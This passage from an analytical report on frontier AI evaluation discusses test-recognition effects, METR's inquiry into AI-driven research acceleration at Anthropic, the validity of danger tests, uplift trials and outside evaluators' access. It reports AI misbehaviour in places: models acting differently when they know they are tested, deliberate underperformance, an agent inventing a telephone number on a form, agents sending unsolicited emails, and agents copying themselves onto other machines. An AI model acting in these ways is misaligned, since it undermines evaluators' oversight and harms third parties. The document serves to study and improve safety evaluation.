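It is harder to report the effect of models recognising that they are being tested. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score beside each safety result, which would show which tests models spot most easily but not how much their behaviour changed. To measure that change, Vishwarupe and colleagues want evaluators to run a matched version of the task that resembles ordinary use, with the same version of the model, and publish both results with their uncertainty. They also want evaluators to record the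 date, tools, budget and any excluded runs, and to set the safety limit in advance. Some danger tests have no ordinary counterpart, and for these they want evaluators to state that the difference is unknown.

If a developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, it could choose a version in which its model behaves well. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to be able to challenge that choice. They also advise evaluators to keep some of their methods private. A developer that knows which signs of test recognition evaluators look for could train a model to stop showing them while it still behaves differently in tests.

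## What does evaluator judgement add when tests run out?

Someone has to interpret even a carefully reported score. This judgement matters more now that models have reached the top of many test suites, especially since the thresholds describe real-world effects rather than scores.

Experts can draw on evidence that tests don't produce, such as interviews, internal forecasts and records of how a company trains its models. But outsiders find a judgement harder to check than a score, and the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it.

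The use of AI to speed up AI research shows both sides of this. The fear is that models will help build better models, which will help even more, until capabilities improve faster than anyone can test them. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system can design its own successor without human help. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and METR each tried to judge how far this process had gone at Anthropic.

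### Where judgement enters

Evaluators use judgement at every stage between a worry and a verdict:

- They choose a threat model. In this case they can consider only a model that replaces all human researchers, or also one that makes those researchers much faster.
- They choose what to measure, such as performance on coding tasks, the amount of code that staff produce, or the rate at which new models improve.
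- They choose how to score it, including which older models set the normal rate of progress.
- They weigh the evidence when it conflicts, for example when staff report enormous gains and benchmarks show modest ones.
- They compare the result with the wording of a threshold, which may have more than one reasonable reading.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had problems at several of these stages. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's threat model left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. Anthropic also relied on a staff survey that METR considered little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer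 as negative when summarising the survey.

In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. But they repeated their objection about acceleration before full automation, because tallying the survey correctly doesn't fill a gap in the threat model.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic does not think its newest model is close to replacing all its researchers, so the dispute is about the other way to meet its threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the policy's conditions for a doubling. Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate. It must compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest extended progress it has observed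 without them.

It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

Tests can help with the first of these conditions, because they measure how fast models improve. They can't measure how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, since its researchers already use AI. Words such as "plausible", "substantial" and "likely" also mean that two careful people could look at the same figures and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

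### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine the question from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and Anthropic's use of AI. They also saw results for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

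In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

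The interval includes values above and below 2, so the index doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. The interval also covers only the statistical uncertainty of one method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, other companies might tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

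The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, by a different argument. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If so, part of the steeper line reflects that jump and may not continue. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but most of the other reasons are in passages that Anthropic removed before publication, so readers cannot weigh them against Ord's objection.

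The index also leaves out much of what researchers do. It covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that "messy" work might not have accelerated as much. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and more autonomous tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the upper end.

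These omissions can make the acceleration look too small or too large. METR pointed out that models' scores in mathematics have not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio of later progress to progress in those years. Anthropic's policy partly protects against this by requiring a comparison with the fastest progress the company has seen without AI.

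### How much of it AI caused

A faster rise in the index is not enough to show that AI caused it. METR needed the internal data to investigate the cause, and this part of its inquiry added the most to what a benchmark could show. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which ruled out the simplest alternative explanation. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they explained why it had lasted.

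METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger role in late 2025. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. AI was mostly helping people work faster.

People who accept these figures could still disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Suppose the pace is exactly twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has raised it by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.67. The pace has therefore doubled if the policy's baseline is the historical rate, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the doubling, but not if the baseline is the pace Anthropic would achieve today without AI.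 The historical rate fits the policy better, because AI would account for all of any increase over the pace without it, making the "substantial part" condition unnecessary.

### Why staff estimates count for little

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls. Those using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering, and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

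The figures of 12 and 2 could both be right. Suppose an advance used to take 100 days, with 55 days of staff work and 45 days of waiting for experiments and training runs. If staff become 12 times as fast, their work takes less than five days. The waiting still takes 45, so the total is about 50 days and the company moves only about twice as fast.

People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR found in an earlier trial that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer over their tasks. In a later survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by an average of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspected they were more cautious because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains.

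Trials that could settle this have become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment at METR that began in August 2025 with newer tools. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably measure the time spent by developers who ran several AI agents at once. Judgement has partly replaced a controlled test here because more developers now refuse to work without AI.

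The amount of code staff produce is no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Other assumptions could give a different figure, and Anthropic would still have to work out how either figure affects the company's pace.

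### From "less than 2" to a crossed threshold

In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

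A year of progress at 1.97 times the old rate is only about 11 days short of two years' progress, which is trivial beside the uncertainty in the estimate. "Less than 2" accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but it gave readers the impression that the company was below the threshold, when the private evidence showed it was too close to tell. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

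In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed more about how to describe a borderline case than about what was happening.

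Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, found no sustained doubling due to AI. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the card estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, estimated it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anyone who relied on released models would have seen the acceleration later or thought it was smaller.

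Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the inquiry as her colleagues' work. After reading the report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's findings support this, since it estimated that the pace had about doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. It also found no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. This last finding is the least secure, because METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the inquiry.

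Anthropic soon reached the same verdict on a different basis. In a share prospectus of 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because the threshold can depend on the expected trend across models as well as on what a single model can do.

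There is a good reason to count expectations, because by the time benchmarks confirm that progress has accelerated, the research responsible is already over. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. A company that waits for the scores will act late, but Anthropic's admission suggests that its staff's judgement had not provided an early warning either.

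The November verdict is hard to test because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It said it was still evaluating the implications. The policy's plans for this situation include security research, much closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and systematic checks of whether models pursue unintended goals. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

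### Who can check the verdict

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

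Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, since helping competitors accelerate would increase the risk that METR was investigating. But safety and commercial interest both favour secrecy here, so an outsider cannot tell which explains a particular redaction.

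McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. The verdict first appeared in the prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

METR had worked under different terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers could therefore assume that they had seen most of what mattered, which readers of the November report could not. However, a company could leave the pilot silently, so one missing from the list of participants might never have joined or might have withdrawn after seeing an unwelcome finding.

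In the pilot, METR assessed companies over a fixed period instead of examining one model at its release. METR (2026) considers this approach much more promising for risks from misaligned AI. The approach also suits a threshold on the pace of a whole company. An evaluator who waited for each public release would have missed the unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

### Interests on both sides

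Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, the same day it set a price range for its public share sale that would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). McCandlish is both Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and a co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so a senior figure in the company's safety policy has a personal stake in its success.

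It is hard to say which way these interests would push the verdict. Crossing a safety threshold can bring costly precautions and attention from regulators, so a company has reasons to deny that it has crossed one. But investors might welcome evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. Companies also have a legal motive to warn investors of risks before selling them shares. These competing interests are a reason to want someone else to check the verdict, though they don't show that it was wrong.

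METR has fewer financial ties. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and tokens. It still depends on developers for access. Anthropic can refuse a future inquiry, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Even so, METR criticised Anthropic's public wording and disclosed the extent of the redactions.

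The inquiry would also be hard to repeat. METR had frequent help from two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best informed on the subject, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Another team with the same documents might have weighed them differently. METR's judgement is still better evidence about the cause of the acceleration than the public benchmarks, because METR could examine explanations that the benchmarks can't distinguish. It is much weaker evidence about whether the factor is slightly below or above 2.

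### Making judgement more reliable

Averaging several people's estimates reduces error if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose each expert's estimate of the speed-up is typically off by 0.5. If their errors are unrelated, the average of five estimates is typically off by only 0.22 (0.5/√5). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the experts discussed the evidence first, the average of five is typically off by 0.39 and the average of 20 by 0.36, so adding more experts helps very little. It is better to collect each person's estimate before the group talks, and to include people who rely on different evidence.

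METR was only partly independent in this sense, since it used Anthropic's data and received feedback from Anthropic's staff. Outsiders working from public information were more independent but had less evidence. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it, while Ord still thought the benchmark scores supported a smaller figure.

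Recorded forecasts also show whose judgement tends to be wrong and in which direction. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. These forecasts were all too low, which is a reason to be wary of reassuring forecasts from the same people, though a few errors about one company are not much of a track record.

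Forecasts of this kind also must be scored against METR's estimate, which is itself a judgement. A forecast of a particular model's benchmark score by a particular date would be easier to score. Anthropic has internal forecasts of how future models will perform, but its redactions prevented METR from describing them. If they remain private, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the expectations behind the November verdict were good.

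Published dissent gives readers some idea of how firm a verdict is. METR acknowledged disagreements within its team, and Brinsa reports that "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment judged the pace to have roughly doubled. Readers don't learn how many disagreed, or whether the dissenters would have said 1.8 or 1.2 times the earlier pace. A list of anonymous individual estimates would have shown this while probably revealing little about how Anthropic trains its models.

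## How valid are these tests, and how could they come closer?

Psychologists have long had to show that a test measures what they say it measures. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the resulting ideas in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The simplest check is to correlate people's test scores with their results on a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the test is meant to predict. A university can check an admissions test against students' later grades, for example.

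Properties such as anxiety have no such criterion, since nobody can observe them directly. For these, Cronbach and Meehl described construct validation, in which researchers write down how the property should relate to things they can observe, then check whether the test scores follow that pattern. This web of expected relations is called a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

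Tests for catastrophic abilities have the same problem, since the criterion would be a catastrophe. But evaluators can write down what they would expect to see if a test worked. If a set of component tasks measures self-replication, for example, models with higher scores should do better at carrying out the whole sequence. The scores should also predict performance on the full sequence better than a general intelligence benchmark does, or the tasks would add nothing specific to replication.

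The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that researchers validate the inferences people draw from a score, not the test itself. In his theory, according to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), the different types of validity are ways of gathering evidence for a particular interpretation or use. The same score can therefore support one decision but not another. For example, a model's failure on a set of hacking puzzles may justify releasing it through a monitored service that the developer can shut off, but not publishing its weights.

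Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this approach to AI. They want evaluators to start with the exact claim and then look for evidence that supports it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide to the method for policymakers, gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result supports the claim that the system can solve such problems, but it does not show that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because that also takes common sense and adaptability.

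Evaluators also need to define a property before they build a test for it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that AI researchers tend to go from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. The dispute over Anthropic's TV boxes, for example, was partly about whether "self-replication" requires a system to copy the part that controls the rest, and running the experiment again could not have settled that question.

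Psychology also shows how easily researchers can accept these ideas without acting on them. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists have measured the relations that Cronbach and Meehl called for, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

### What two reviews found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well AI researchers validate their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and used keywords, a language model and then human judgement to select 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered the same questions about each benchmark's definition, tasks, scoring and claims.

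Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that merely suggested their design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

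The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other: when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is roughly what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The review also covers benchmarks of every kind, such as tests of reasoning and coding, and it did not include system cards, where developers publish many of their danger tests. Danger tests could therefore be better or worse than the average benchmark in the review. But a developer who wants to know how to validate a danger test will find few good examples in the wider field.

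Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, looked at tests closer to this report's subject. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, persuasion, exploiting flaws in a reward, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs.

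Three of the researchers scored each pair for construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. They then combined the scores with the direction of each study's findings. A study with mostly cautionary scores would count as "weakly plausible" evidence if it found the property and "weakly implausible" if it did not. These labels describe the strength of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

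No study had high external validity; 24 of the 25 pairs scored "caution" and one scored "insufficient". Content validity was almost as poor, with only one "reasonable" score, for a study of situational awareness. Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible.

Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported replication in 11 of 32 systems. Black and colleagues, who created RepliBench, concluded that the models of the time fell short of it. Both studies received the same three scores, so the rules treated them as cancelling each other out.

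However, the two findings are compatible, because a model that can copy itself on a prepared machine may still lack some abilities it would need to replicate in the real world. Uuk and colleagues could have split the property into copying on a prepared machine and surviving without help. This would have been more informative than "speculative", because the evidence would have favoured the first and counted against the second.

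The verdict also depended on a questionable score. The scoring guide includes an example of insufficient content validity in which autonomous replication is tested through isolated subtasks that are never joined together. This fairly describes RepliBench, yet two of the three raters gave it "caution". If either had followed the example, RepliBench would have counted as speculative, and the overall verdict on replication would probably have risen to weakly plausible. The third rater marked both studies as insufficient, which would have left the verdict unchanged.

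Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this subjectivity. All three raters gave the same score in 60% of cases, and a standard chance-corrected measure of agreement was only 0.24. The researchers attribute the low figure partly to the raters choosing "caution" 78.7% of the time, and report that a measure less sensitive to such imbalance gives 0.67. But if almost four-fifths of the ratings are the same, the scale does little to separate good studies from bad ones. The raters also shared an input, because they used AI models to suggest possible flaws and did not strictly separate those suggestions from their own scoring.

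When Uuk and colleagues recalculated the verdicts for a stricter and a more lenient rater, the verdict on situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". The verdict on strategic deception, which had seven assessments, was the most stable and never fell below "weakly plausible".

The review's evidence is also old. Its search for studies ended in August 2025 and the models date from mid-2025 at the latest, so it includes none of the 2026 experiments in which agents broke into other machines and set up copies there. Those experiments would strengthen the case that models can replicate across weakly defended machines, but they would do less to improve external validity because their targets were so easy.

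No one can check these verdicts against the truth either. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework includes criterion validity, which is how well a test agrees with an accepted standard. Uuk and colleagues left it out because no such standard exists for any of the eight properties. Their rules for combining scores have the same problem, because validating them would require knowing how plausible loss of control really is.

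### Is realistic evidence out of reach?

Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible research may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. Weak evidence would then reflect a limit on what anyone can test, rather than show that models lack the ability. They state this in the paper's abstract but don't develop the argument. One possible argument is that a test of uncontrolled replication is responsible only if somebody can stop the system, and a system that somebody can stop is not yet out of control.

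This argument is convincing for the final stage of a loss of control, but it doesn't explain the scores in the review. To earn a "reasonable" score for external validity, a study should test several families of models, vary the prompts, check whether models recognise the test, and use conditions that approximate real use. Only the last requirement could conflict with safety. One of the persuasion studies, for example, lost marks partly because its participants were too similar, and researchers can responsibly recruit a more varied sample.

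How close a test can come to real conditions also depends on the danger. For hacking, it can come very close, because a company can let evaluators attack its own defended network. In biology, novices can practise on a harmless virus, but no ethical trial could have them acquire a pathogen and hide the work from the police. For self-replication, evaluators could build a large closed network with defenders who try to remove every copy of the system. They could then measure how long copies survive and how many new ones they make, which the published tests don't measure. They still wouldn't learn how the system would fare on the internet, where no single owner can switch everything off.

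When evaluators cannot get direct evidence of a danger, they can measure its parts and calculate the rest, as engineers do for accidents they cannot stage. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have begun to adapt risk analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation, though their use for frontier AI remains limited. But it is hard to know how the parts combine. Uuk and colleagues declined to merge their eight verdicts into one estimate for loss of control because no validated model specifies how the properties interact.

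They also recommend monitoring models after release and reporting incidents. This provides evidence from real conditions, as the intrusion into Hugging Face did. But the evidence comes only after an incident has happened, and Uuk and colleagues concede that people might be unable to detect, trace or recover from the worst incidents.

They also propose that regulators should expect less evidence for risks that are inherently harder to test. It would be unreasonable to demand a demonstration that nobody could safely perform. However, if regulators excused every gap in the evidence this way, no result could count as evidence against a danger. Regulators could avoid this by asking evaluators to state in advance which results from feasible tests would lower their concern, and by excusing only the gaps left by tests that are too dangerous to run.

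### Checking component scores against whole tasks

A component test is useful only if its scores predict performance on the whole activity, which evaluators can partly check. They could run ten models on RepliBench, use the results to predict how each would do in an end-to-end test such as Palisade's, and then run that test. The end-to-end tasks would have to stay secret, or developers could train their models on them and spoil the comparison.

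In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest a numerical standard for checks of this kind. They would describe tasks along several dimensions and calculate how similar any two are. A proxy would have to predict performance on other safe tasks within a set range of similarity before evaluators extended its results to the dangerous task. For example, they suggest it should account for more than 25% of the variation in results not used to build the prediction (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25).

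An R² of 0.25 is a low bar for a safety decision. At that level, using the proxy would reduce the typical prediction error by only 13% compared with guessing the average every time (1 − √0.75 ≈ 0.13). The dangerous task may also be less similar to the proxy than any task researchers have checked it against, and measured similarity depends on which dimensions they chose to count.

Models also tend to improve at everything together, so almost any test looks predictive. Across several generations of models, a mathematics benchmark would probably predict success at hacking, even though it doesn't test hacking. Evaluators should therefore check whether the component scores predict better than general ability alone.

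The number of models is another constraint. If evaluators found a correlation of 0.5 between component and end-to-end scores in ten models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86. They would need many more models, including some that succeed at the whole task and some that fail. Closely related models would add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. End-to-end tests are also expensive to build and run. Still, evaluators have already run both kinds of test on many models, so they could start at little expense by comparing the results for the models they share.

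### Larger uplift studies, with a stated limit

For threats that involve a person, Vaccaro and colleagues want trials with three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the first and third gives the uplift. The model-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. This condition suits written plans and computer tasks, but it cannot be used in a trial like Hong and colleagues', where someone has to do the pipetting.

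Their main measure is the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has made a previously incapable person capable. A small trial could produce that sign by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, a group of 20 will have no successes in more than a third of trials. A single success among the people with the model would then give an infinite ratio even if the model had no effect.

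Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical advice is more useful. Most behavioural scientists worry mainly about false alarms, but in a safety study it is worse to miss a real effect. Researchers should decide on the smallest effect that would matter and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim that a model is safe, they should show that any effect lies below a limit they set in advance, since a statistically non-significant result would not be enough.

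The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on the smallest effect it is designed to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect of concern. With the 6.6% success rate of the internet group in Hong and colleagues' trial, the usual approximation gives about 53 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 per group to detect a doubling. Their trial had groups of 76 and 77, which is enough to detect a fivefold increase but far too few to detect a doubling.

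The trial therefore could not rule out a doubling, but it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a fivefold advantage on the three central tasks. A regulator who wanted to exclude a doubling would have to pay to test more than 1,000 novices in a laboratory, or give more people easier tasks that are less closely linked to the threat.

Because such trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This would save a lot of work if the predictions were accurate. But each trial of one model supplies only one data point, and models are already near the maximum score on many biology benchmarks, so scores may level off while uplift continues to grow. For the next few years, such predictions could help evaluators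 decide which models to test first, but they could not replace the trials.

### Tests in the real world

Some researchers have tried to make tests more realistic by running a few long tasks outside the laboratory. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use the term "open-world evaluation" for long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers judge mainly by reading records of what the model did. People may step in when something unrelated to the tested ability blocks the model. The group started a project, CRUX, to run these evaluations regularly.

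In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, which Apple approved ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the model had lost track of where to find its login details.

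The records included details that a pass-or-fail score would have left out. When a form asked for a telephone number, the model invented one instead of asking for help. Development and submission cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, the model reorganised its work without anyone suggesting it and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

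The task is harmless, but parts of it resemble the steps of self-replication. The model had to manage credentials, satisfy an outside company's procedures and keep working for days. These parts are more realistic than a component test that uses a simulated service. However, people had opened the Apple account, so the experiment did not test whether a model could pass an identity check.

A single success shows that a model can do something but is weak evidence of how often it would. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cannot rank models properly, that other researchers cannot reproduce them exactly, and that interventions make it hard to separate the model's work from the researchers'. Researchers' help is realistic in a test of misuse, since a criminal would willingly solve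 a website's puzzle for a model, but in a test of autonomous replication it might remove the obstacle that would have stopped the model.

Tests in real settings can also affect people who have not agreed to take part. In AI Village, an earlier project with several agents, the agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and AISI's runs on the live internet led to attempts against real organisations. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second, automated system that watches the agent and flags problems as they occur. To test dangerous abilities, evaluators would also have to use a harmless counterpart of the task or get permission from everyone it affected. Open-world tests can give better evidence about the ordinary skills a threat requires, but they have the same ethical limit as other tests when the task itself is harmful.

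### More access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often have less information and less time than the developer's own staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time evaluators can run existing tests, but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

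Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the model's reasoning, with a version that has no safety training and with filters off | System prompt, main topics in the training data, statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
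| AL2 | Train the model on the evaluators' data and see the probabilities of its possible next words | How the developer ran its tests, and details of the tools the model can use | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access mainly reduces the risk that a test misses a dangerous ability the model has (a false negative). Evaluators who can train a model may bring out abilities that prompts don't reveal, and those who can examine its internal workings may notice that it is deliberately underperforming. Access to the model's output probabilities also gives more precise estimates from fewer runs. More time and information can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can try to reproduce a surprising result before they report it.

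Each level of access has drawbacks for the developer. Evaluators could work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a leak of training data or methods could help attackers. At AL3, evaluators might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Developers also have to assign staff to the work, and a longer evaluation may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that existing safeguards, such as running the tests on the developer's servers, can handle most of these risks, and that companies could offer AL2 now. They have less evidence for their confidence about AL3, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried that level of access on a closed model.

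Access helps evaluators elicit a model's capabilities, but it cannot make an invalid proxy valid. It may not give the public much assurance either, because a developer can leave the evaluators' evidence out of the published report, as Anthropic did with most of METR's best evidence.

### Stated assumptions and the EU's Code

Better reporting is the easiest improvement. Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to justify the assumptions that connect a test to their safety claim. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define precisely what they are measuring, list what the test leaves out, and explain how they chose the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues add that evaluators should state what would follow from a success, record every human intervention, publish their logs, and report the cost.

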